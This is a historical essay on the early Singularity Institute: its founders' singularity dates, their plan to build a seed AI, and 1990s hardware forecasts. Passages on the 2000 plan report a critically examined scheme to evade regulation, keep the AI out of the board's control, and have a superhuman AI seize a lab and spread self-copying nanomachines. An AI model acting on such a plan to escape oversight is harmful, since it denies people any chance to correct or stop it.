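# Early singularity dates and the plan to build AI first: what histories of AI safety leave out

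## What the early movement expected and what later accounts usually say

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field grew out of a small group who argued on internet mailing lists in the 1990s about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than humans. In 2000, some of them founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

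Accounts of how AI safety began usually say that a few people saw, long before the subject was respectable, that a superhuman AI could be a catastrophe, and founded an institute to prevent it. MIRI now describes itself in much the same way, as "among the first to recognize" the invention of artificial superintelligence as the most important event of the century, and a potentially catastrophic one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given MIRI grants, has written that MIRI's mission in 2000 was to "help humanity prepare".

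The outline isn't false. The circle took its central idea from the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who listed human extinction among the possible results in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and called the prospect "pretty bad". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main thinker, accepted in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) that superintelligent machines might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms.

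But the same people had other expectations that later accounts often leave out. They gave dates. On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky announced a plan to reach superhuman AI, with a target date of 2010. They also meant to build the machine themselves. The institute's first stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. And they thought programmers would write such a mind by hand. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected this to take a tremendous amount of original coding.

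The founders were trying to build AI themselves, but someone who knows only the short version of this history will picture them trying to hold off a dangerous invention.

### The people and the mailing list

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented his 1993 paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he expected that trend to lead to an intelligence greater than human, in a single computer, a large network, or people joined very closely to their machines. He also allowed for a biological route. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress of every kind, including the creation of still more intelligent successors, with each step taking less time than the one before. Past that point, people would have to discard their existing models of the future.

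Vinge credited the statistician I. J. Good with describing the runaway in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion", so the idea was not new in 1993. Vinge added a bleaker view of control. He didn't believe that laws could stop the development, because a country or company that gave up an advance in automation would leave it to a competitor. He also didn't believe that anyone could keep a much faster mind locked up for long. He thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. The plan that Yudkowsky published seven years later was one way of using that freedom.

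People who took Vinge seriously could find each other and debate his ideas on the Extropians list, an email list for followers of Extropianism, a strongly individualist branch of transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to pass the limits of human biology. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he organised a debate. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the concept, 13 did so, Vinge answered them, and anyone could join in on the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

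Yudkowsky was a very young participant. The Timelines chronology gives his birth date as September 1979, so he was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" and 20 when the institute began. He first saw the word "singularity" in one of Vinge's books. By 1999 he wanted something more practical than the Extropians offered. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), which announced a new list, he passed on complaints that the old one had too little discussion of what to do now and that nobody talking there had the resources to do anything. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible", and he hoped that "Internet tycoons" would join. That September he asked the Extropians how organisations such as the Extropy Institute had started and where their early funders came from.

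Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had also spent several years on the Extropians list, where he met Yudkowsky, according to the November 2005 version of Wikipedia's article on the Singularity Institute. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the Timelines chronology. The Wikipedia article gives the date as 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. Her place among the founders is well supported, though, because the institute named all three in a later short history, which described both Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. The institute was founded in Atlanta and moved to California in 2005.

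### Five terms

*Singularity*, as the founders used the word, means the point at which technology creates an intelligence greater than human, after which the future becomes unpredictable. The word later spread. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short guide to the organisations with "Singularity" in their names, Fox (2013) counted three major meanings and contrasted Yudkowsky's, an intelligence explosion, with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who meant accelerating technological change in general. Yudkowsky later advised readers to forget the word, which he said had a much narrower meaning when the institute began. Dates for "the singularity" are therefore comparable only if the writers mean the same event.

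Yudkowsky quotes an older definition of a *Singularitarian* as a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In the *Principles*, he deliberately changed this to someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". A forecaster could no longer qualify just by holding an opinion about the future but had to do something to bring it about, and Yudkowsky singled out "act" as the key word.

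A *seed AI* is a program that starts below human ability and is designed to improve itself repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next, until it passes the human level. Yudkowsky coined the term, according to an earlier version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry. When the institute announced its tax-exempt status in April 2001, it named building a seed AI as its long-term purpose. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, carried the announcement on its news site.

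*Friendly AI*, also Yudkowsky's term, is an AI whose goals remain good for humans as it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to any system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far its abilities exceed those of humans. It ruled out methods that depend on keeping the AI limited or giving it false beliefs. Yudkowsky argued that such methods may work for a while but then fail completely once the system outgrows them.

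Seed AI and Friendly AI were parts of one project. The institute intended to build the AI itself, and friendliness was a requirement for it. A historian who describes Friendly AI but leaves out seed AI therefore makes the institute look like a watchdog.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, or to misremember one's own forecast as closer to the result, after learning what happened. A newcomer who reads a selective history has no memory of the period to distort, but may still overrate the founders' foresight because the writer has left out the forecasts that would lower the newcomer's opinion of it.

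### How to test for an omission

The test compares what the founders and their circle wrote at the time, in emails, web pages, plans and statements of purpose, with later recollections and retellings by people who already knew part of the outcome. The year 2010 has passed without a superhuman machine, and the leading AI companies now make their systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data, rather than having programmers write out the contents of a mind. Vinge's range of dates runs to 2030, so it is still open.

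Documents from the time also need care. The best are messages in the Extropians list archive, since each carries the date it was sent. Web pages are harder to use because they could be revised later. The surviving text of the *Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it in April 2001, and in at least one passage he looks back on his opinion that a superintelligent being would be "super-ethical", which he no longer holds with the same confidence. The page therefore isn't proof of what he thought on the earlier date. *The Plan to Singularity* has a similar history, but Yudkowsky marked the change clearly with a note that much of the plan became obsolete once the institute existed.

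A later writer who relies on a single contemporary document can repeat its mistakes. The charter of the Singularitarian mailing list dates the list's launch to "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but that day was a Thursday. The announcement to which Yudkowsky attached the charter gives the planned launch date as April 11th, which was a Sunday, so "March" is almost certainly a slip. The Timelines chronology repeats this minor error.

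A fact missing from a later account counts as an omission here only if the founders stated it publicly and gave it weight, the later writer is describing the same period or decision, and without it a reader will misunderstand what the founders expected or were trying to do. The target date, the aim of building AI and the assumption of hand-programming can all meet this standard in a history of the institute's founding, but not in a notice about last year's budget. Fox's choice to name only Yudkowsky as founder doesn't meet it. Fox explains in a comment under the post that he had concentrated on the headline personality, which is unfair to the Atkinses but doesn't change a reader's idea of the institute's purpose.

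Short accounts must leave things out, and a writer with two sentences for the year 2000 can reasonably drop the programming assumptions. Omissions are informative only when they consistently make the group look better or worse. If a group made ten notable claims, five of which look good today and five bad, a writer who picked four without regard to how they turned out would pick only good ones once in 42 times. One such account might be luck, but twenty would be strong evidence of selection if they were written independently. Short histories seldom are. Many take their facts from the same few pages, so twenty accounts may be worth only two or three independent ones.

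A one-sided history doesn't reveal a motive either. An organisation introducing itself to the public will naturally pick out the parts of its past that led to its present work. If that work is warning about AI, it will keep the early warnings and leave out the early plan to build AI. Routine editing has a similar effect. An editor marked the LessWrong entry on seed AI as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build one. The editor was right, but deleting the sentence would also remove a trace of the original aim.

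Some accounts do mention the early plan to build AI. The short Wikipedia article from 2005 includes in its first sentence the goal of turning a theory of Friendly AI into working software. MIRI wrote in a January 2024 strategy update that its goal at its founding was "to accelerate to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible". Any pattern would be in how often accounts leave out awkward details and in which direction those omissions lean, so the accounts that include such details should be counted too.

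Later recollections can be accurate. In July 2010, Vinge spoke at a conference on applications of AI. His friends had by then started asking him whether the singularity was on schedule. According to his notes for the talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he told the audience that in 1993 he had said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that, barring catastrophe, he still thought so. His 1993 paper gives the same two years in nearly the same words.

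## Dates given for the singularity, 1993 to 1999

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was one of several predictions that writers on the future of computing made in the 1990s. Most of these writers estimated how many operations a human brain carries out each second, compared that with the speed of the computers of the day, and worked out how long computer power would have to keep doubling to close the gap. This method gives a date for hardware parity, when a computer has as much raw processing power as a brain.

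A machine with that much power still needs software before it can think like a person, so human-level AI may come later than parity. A singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence, so it may come later still. Ray Kurzweil dated these last two separately. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue kept by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the same year for his 2005 book and also mentions his date for the singularity, around 2045. Saying that Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2029 therefore places it about sixteen years earlier than he did.

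### Vinge's range

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the body, he gave the dates 2005 and 2030 in answer to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge wanted fixed dates so that his prediction could be proved wrong. He could have taken a warning from I. J. Good's 1965 opinion, quoted in the same paper, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. According to AI Impacts, Good's estimate by 1970 was 1993, give or take a decade.

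Vinge's forecast of the singularity allowed for routes other than AI, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building an artificial one. AI Impacts lists his forecast among dates for human-level AI, as less than thirty years from 1993. The entry omits both the other routes and his outer limit of 2030.

Vinge's confidence came largely from the trend in hardware, but he knew that people disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. He described an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's own range. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that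 single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if neurons really were that powerful, or if Roger Penrose or John Searle, two well-known critics of machine intelligence, turned out to be right. In that case, he expected growth in hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements needed. This hedge is better than a bare "perhaps" because it gives readers something to look for before 2030.

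In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the Australian writer Broderick (2001) described a talk in February 1995 at which Vinge mentioned, with a smile, that fans of the singularity had formed a "2014 Club" whose date was 13 May. Broderick also reported that Daniel Clemmensen expected minds and machines linked through the internet to begin rewriting themselves, maybe around 2006, though Clemmensen thought it illogical to predict the date even ten years ahead. Broderick wrote that Vinge expected the singularity "by perhaps 2025 or 2030", so by 2001 a sympathetic writer was already quoting only the late end of the range.

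### Measuring a brain in instructions per second

Unlike Vinge, Moravec published a calculation, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and programmers had written robot vision software that did a similar job. He estimated that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If it computes as densely throughout, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

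Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the chess comparison adds little support for his estimate.

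The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He didn't think anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he asked when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough. Computer power had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that $1,000 computers would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

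That date is for hardware. For abilities, Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape slowly covered by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He thought that at the present rate the water would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. He therefore left roughly twenty years or more between a cheap computer as powerful as a brain and machines that could do everything people do.

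Even well-informed readers confuse forecasts of computing power with forecasts of AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary conversation in which the Moravec of 1988 predicts strong AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that this was probably a misreading. The passage he found in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) is about computing power. Moravec expected that, if progress kept up its pace, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030.

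Another commenter in that discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the 1988 book and reported that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass humans in every important way within 50 years. Ten years later, Moravec still expected it to take 50 years, which is the habit Platt had complained about.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate of the computing power a human-level machine would need. He based his upper estimate on the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, with 5,000 synapses each and each synapse carrying about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom estimated that if computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, the best machines would reach the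 lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The
 last two dates fit the unrounded product better than the rounded one. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such a machine.

These dates were already in the draft that Bostrom (1997) finished on 10 December, so they aren't later revisions. He was less sure of them than a reader might infer from the arithmetic, because he thought that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, had little predictive value beyond about 2012. His range of 2015 to 2024 therefore extends the trend past the point where he trusted it.

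The broader claim that people remember comes from the published version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom said that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The 1997 draft also uses the word, so the defence is fair. But he gave no probability in 1997, and a reader at the time could easily have taken him to think the event more likely than not.

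### The calculation of 1996

Unlike Moravec and Bostrom, Yudkowsky tried to calculate what would happen after parity. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an email of 18 November, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" and gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The blogger Laurel Papworth copied out the essay's central passage in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) and compared it to a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would soon make up a third of the world's population.

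Yudkowsky began with the familiar rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restated it as every two years *of work*, because engineers have to design each new generation of machines. Suppose that AIs as capable as human engineers take over that work. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and they move onto the new hardware. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total time is

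2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

The sum never passes four, however many terms it has. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have gone by and the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start. If *t* is the number of years since AIs reached human level, the speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original, which is a point on a hyperbola. The machines are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times as fast after three and a half. At four years the formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. According to AI Impacts, another forecaster, Eder, had already argued in 1993 for a singularity in 2035, based partly on hyperbolic growth in the human population.

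No real computer can be infinitely fast, so the four years can at best mean "soon after". The calculation also assumes that only the engineers' thinking speed limits how quickly a new generation of chips can be produced. Bostrom noted a year later that a chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that a new chip took about 400 engineers. AIs might replace the engineers, but a designer who thinks a thousand times faster doesn't speed up factory construction to match. The intervals of a few weeks near the end of the series would require a very different way of manufacturing.

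Yudkowsky told readers to take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". He probably meant that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021, since Moravec and Bostrom used the same three inputs to date hardware parity. If human-level software were ready as soon as the hardware was, the four-year series would put the singularity in 2025. AI Impacts instead takes 2021 as the date of the singularity, which is understandable because the word "Singularity" comes immediately before.

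The 2021 date may not have been in the essay from the start. AI Impacts dates the essay to 1996 but lists it as version 1.2.5, so Yudkowsky had revised it, and Papworth was quoting the text on his site in 2005.

Papworth's quotation doesn't include the values he used for the three inputs, but a reconstruction shows how much the date depends on them. Suppose he started from a computer that performed 10¹² operations a second in 1996 and a brain that performs 10¹⁷. Computers would need to become 100,000 times faster, which is about 16.6 doublings. These would take 24.9 years at 18 months each, ending in 2021, or 33.2 years at two years each, ending in 2029. The table gives the year of parity for other combinations, always starting from 10¹² in 1996.

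| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's estimate) | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper estimate) | 2013 | 2021 | 2029 |

All of these inputs were respectable in the late 1990s, yet the answers differ by 26 years. The match with 2021 does not prove that the reconstruction is right. An estimate of about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, with a doubling time of two years, would also give 2021. An estimate of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ would give the same year if Yudkowsky had added the four years of acceleration and meant the singularity, though his wording, and only his wording, suggests that he meant parity.

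Yudkowsky soon published doubts about the essay, though not about the date it gave for the singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had got "large chunks of it wrong". His example was his belief that superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. By September 1998 he was no longer sure that his survival followed from their being ethical.

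### Hardware without the software

All these forecasts share the weakness that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program that makes it think. Both critics and the forecasters themselves said so at the time. Vinge expected that devising the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and that self-aware machines would therefore need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. According to AI Impacts, Waltz had predicted in 1988 that human-level hardware would arrive in 2017, and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years.

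Moravec gave the fullest reply. He argued that AI had done badly for decades because its researchers had used very weak machines. Between 1960 and 1990 computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly enough to match an insect. A growing number of research groups had to share less funding, so they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

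He also thought that the best kind of software changed as computers became more powerful. At 1 MIPS, carefully handwritten code gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable parts that a learning procedure could set them better than an overworked programmer could. His example was Sphinx II, a speech recogniser whose word detectors came from an automatic process that used hundreds of hours of recorded speech. On this view, faster hardware makes up for much of the missing software because it lets machines learn things that nobody knows how to program.

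This is a serious argument, and better than a promise that someone will find a solution. However, Moravec could match tasks to computing power only up to about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and he conceded that beyond this "the data fades".

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner, programmers need to copy only its starting structure and a few learning rules, and can leave the rest to experience. In what he called "a wild guess", Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough for this in about fifteen years, by 2012. The 2033 date depends on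 that guess as much as on any calculation about chips.

Kurzweil believed that the understanding needed for the software was itself growing exponentially. His chapter *The Six Epochs* (2005) has a parable about a man who watches for lily pads on his lake. The pads double every few days, yet for months he sees only tiny patches. On this view, slow progress so far is no evidence that the goal is far away. But there is no unit for how well people understand intelligence, as there is for the speed of a chip, so it is hard to tell whether that understanding is growing exponentially.

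The first of the hardware dates was met on time, at least on the low estimate of the brain's computing power. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This exceeded Moravec's estimate for a brain, and the date was within the predicted range of 2004 to 2008. But Bostrom also wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Moravec could answer that one supercomputer in a government laboratory was no use to AI researchers, and that his own test was a $1,000 machine. But in 2009 he too became more cautious, writing that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because the fall in computer costs had slowed. Grace (2015) found no sign of the slowdown and judged that recent hardware prices were in line with his earlier forecast.

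Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, asked how much hardware a seed AI would need, whereas sceptics usually accepted that the hardware would exist and doubted that anyone would know what to do with it. A crude design might take a hundred times the power of the brain. If human programmers proved more efficient than the process that wires a brain, a tenth of the brain's power might be enough, and the program could perhaps run on the internet of the time. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which is ten doublings of computing power, or fifteen years at 18 months per doubling.

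That uncertainty makes 2021 a much weaker forecast, but it was also an opportunity. If the right program could run on existing machines, a few people on a mailing list might write it themselves instead of waiting for faster chips. Directly after giving the figure of 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he would "like to do it sooner", and from 1999 onwards the dates he gave were targets for his own project. He later said that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

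## The plan to build the first superhuman AI, 1999 to 2002

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to map the full path to the singularity. He had just seen how a new programming language could lead to a program that improves its own code, and then to a superhuman mind. By late June he was writing up that path. In *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians list that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals.

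Yudkowsky kept to that distinction in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. He gave 2010 as the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he also made the date conditional on starting soon. The plan therefore includes both the years in which he thought various technologies would arrive if nobody intervened and the years by which he wanted his own project to finish. His case for building AI depends on the gap between them.

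### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, had predicted it for 2015, according to a 1995 article in *Wired*. Yudkowsky used this and other expert guesses to estimate a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and even odds that it would arrive by 2012. After reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

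He estimated that AI and devices joining a brain to a computer would arrive in 2020, and uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. He labelled these dates "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each assumed that progress would continue at its present pace and that none of the other technologies had arrived to speed it up. He called the dates best guesses and did not show how he had reached them.

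On these dates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI, and he didn't expect humanity to survive that long. He thought powerful organisations would develop the military uses as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else out, and immediately use their advantage for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations would try to seize control. He thought nanotechnological weapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. He expected most of the Earth's population to become casualties and saw "a significant probability" that humanity would die out, perhaps with all other life in the solar system.

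Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble picturing how this would happen. He had found no explanation of the stages that nanotechnology would pass through, what it could do at each, or how long the software would take. This is a large gap in an argument about a war, because those details determine whether a weapon gives its first owner a decisive advantage.

He considered other options. He did not think a ban would work, because he believed that suppressing a technology only does more damage and that in any large group at least one person will do whatever the rest are worried about. Survival stations in space might preserve the species, but only a fraction of the people then alive. He expected uploading to arrive thirty years too late and thought it much harder to speed up than AI. He expected AI to arrive only ten years too late, and it was easy to invest in. If a small group could bring it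 forward from 2020 to 2010, a superhuman mind might exist in time to prevent the war. He preferred 2005 because nanotechnology might also come early.

To give the AI a way of stopping a war, he wanted the institute to keep a small laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Once superhuman, the AI would use the laboratory to develop full molecular nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days. Its machines would spread and copy themselves until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The AI would therefore win the race by inventing the feared technology itself, and people would be safe only if its goals were good.

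In *The next 100 months*, an email of 18 October, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the timetable he hoped for. In July 2007, the institute would issue a press release that mentioned a test of an AI but avoided the word "Singularity". On 8 January 2008, it would borrow the spare capacity of every computer on the planet and start a seed AI. At 9 a.m. Eastern time, the program would begin to rewrite itself wholesale. By 10 a.m. it would control the basement laboratory, by 11 a.m. its machines would be copying themselves throughout the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the singularity would occur everywhere, with "no time to panic".

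This was partly a joke, but the plan he published ten weeks later has the same main elements: a sudden breakthrough, a basement laboratory and a public that learns of the event only when it is over.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, writes that, as he understands it, this fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. The plan supports this, since it proposes the institute as a means of winning the race. But for the date, Garfinkel relies on an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". In the plan, Yudkowsky gave it only even odds of arriving by 2010, so someone who reads only the essay will think he was more certain of the date than he was.

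### Two programmers and $100,000

Yudkowsky wanted a few people to start an industry, since he didn't expect them to write a superhuman mind by themselves. They would first release a programming language called Flare and a set of AI tools called Aicore, both open source, so anyone could use and improve the code for free. The tools would make ordinary software cheaper to write, so companies would adopt them, and thousands of programmers would add to them, as had happened with the Linux operating system. The institute would eventually use the results to build a seed AI and rent a supercomputer for the final run, for perhaps a couple of million dollars for a few days.

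Yudkowsky called his schedule for the first steps "wild guesses". He hoped to release Flare within six months to a year, and to have AI tools that did something impressive two or three years after handing Flare over to another programmer. A version fit for business would take another year. He didn't expect many users for at least four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He thought that if the industry was under way in four years, it should be possible to do the rest in six.

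"The rest" included the seed AI, which he described as the deepest research project humanity would ever face. He gave no schedule for it and thought working one out would be pointless. The six years are what remains after subtracting four from ten. The 2010 target therefore came from his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive, and he had no independent estimate of how long building a mind would take.

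Yudkowsky thought the project needed around $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for at least three years. This would pay for one programmer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. The legal work of setting up a nonprofit would probably cost $10,000. With no money, at least three part-time volunteers could begin, though slowly.

These sums were meant to keep two people at work long enough to attract larger sums. He wrote that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the singularity. With about $10 million, he thought, the institute could get as far as it needed to with Flare and Aicore if it had unlimited time. With between $100 million and $1 billion, in his view, it should definitely reach the singularity and might even beat the deadline. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would supply most of the money.

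Yudkowsky also expected opposition from the public and governments. He wanted his group to be prepared to resist any attempt to regulate AI and, if regulations passed, to evade them. He thought they should keep copies of their work in several countries and might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground and hide the names of contributors.

He also saw a danger in the institute's own board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run, and the board is made up of wealthy donors who liked the idea of a singularity without really believing in it. They lose their nerve, or demand that the programmers add something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. To prevent this, he wanted the engineers to make the final decisions about the AI and to have contracts that would let them leave together and take the code with them.

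This was partly impatience, but he also thought that people who didn't understand the design would make it more dangerous by meddling. He wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. But the arrangement removed the people most likely to call for a delay. He trusted that anyone who knew the AI intimately would be unlikely to do something "blatantly suicidal", and thought this was enough. Knowing the AI well protects against recklessness, but not against an honest mistake that all the engineers share.

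### From an industry to a private team

In January 2000, Yudkowsky insisted that a true mind was too complex for any single team to build with realistic funding. He argued that a team that tried to do it alone would spend all its resources on a few simple algorithms and the beginnings of some tools.

He changed his mind within the year. On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding, he marked large parts of the plan as obsolete, according to Timelines. In a note at the top of the surviving text, he explained that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not plan to use open source. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, replacing the plan's entire sequence of technologies. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

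His reason was that he understood seed AI better, thanks to the second version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had rushed out that May. He had not built anything in the meantime to show that a small team could succeed.

The hardware he planned to use also shrank. In October 1999, he imagined running the AI on all the world's spare computers. By January 2000 he had dropped that idea, mainly because such a public project would be likely to attract regulation, and had settled on renting a supercomputer. A year later he was considering a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers linked to work as one, which might fit in a single room.

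The change to a private team also removed a safeguard, though he may not have thought of it as one. With an open-source project, outsiders could have seen how far the work had got and pointed out mistakes.

In the plan, Yudkowsky had worried that AI in every business could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", and he had decided not to help bring that about. Yet the industry he wanted to create would have given anyone increasingly capable AI tools, including people with no interest in his precautions. A private team would at least avoid that risk, provided it really was much closer to success than anyone else.

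### From 2025 to 2008

By January 2001, Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list that he had moved his date for the singularity from 2025 to 2008. Jim Fehlinger, an admirer who had come across Yudkowsky's articles in 1997, quoted the line in *What's in store for 2008?* (Fehlinger, 2001) and asked what it was based on. He recalled that Yudkowsky had predicted 2035 before he predicted 2025. Fehlinger was pleased that the singularity would now come before he had paid off his mortgage.

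But he didn't believe it. He listed what he expected of an ordinary desktop computer in 2008, including gigabytes of memory and hundreds of gigabytes of storage, and thought such machines would still be too crude for real intelligence, even if someone connected every computer on the planet. He thought only a hardware breakthrough might change that, and he doubted that a new kind of chip would be in production by then. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on hardware or software.

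Yudkowsky (2001) answered the same day, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, and gave four reasons. The main one was software. He no longer thought of the singularity as a distant day when the whole human race would pool its computers and expertise, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network".

He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that the brain's basic components run at only about 200 cycles a second. Many mental operations consist of steps that must happen in sequence, and such slow components can finish them in time only by doing an enormous amount of work in parallel. A spreadsheet running on a processor that slow would also need massive parallel power. A fast computer can do the steps in order, so it doesn't need to match the brain's total number of operations.

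The argument reasonably shows that a computer might be able to skip some of the brain's work. A processor running at a billion cycles a second, which people could buy in 2001, is five million times as fast as a component running at 200. But how much it could skip depends on how much of the brain's work exists only to make up for slow components, and Yudkowsky offered no measurement of this.

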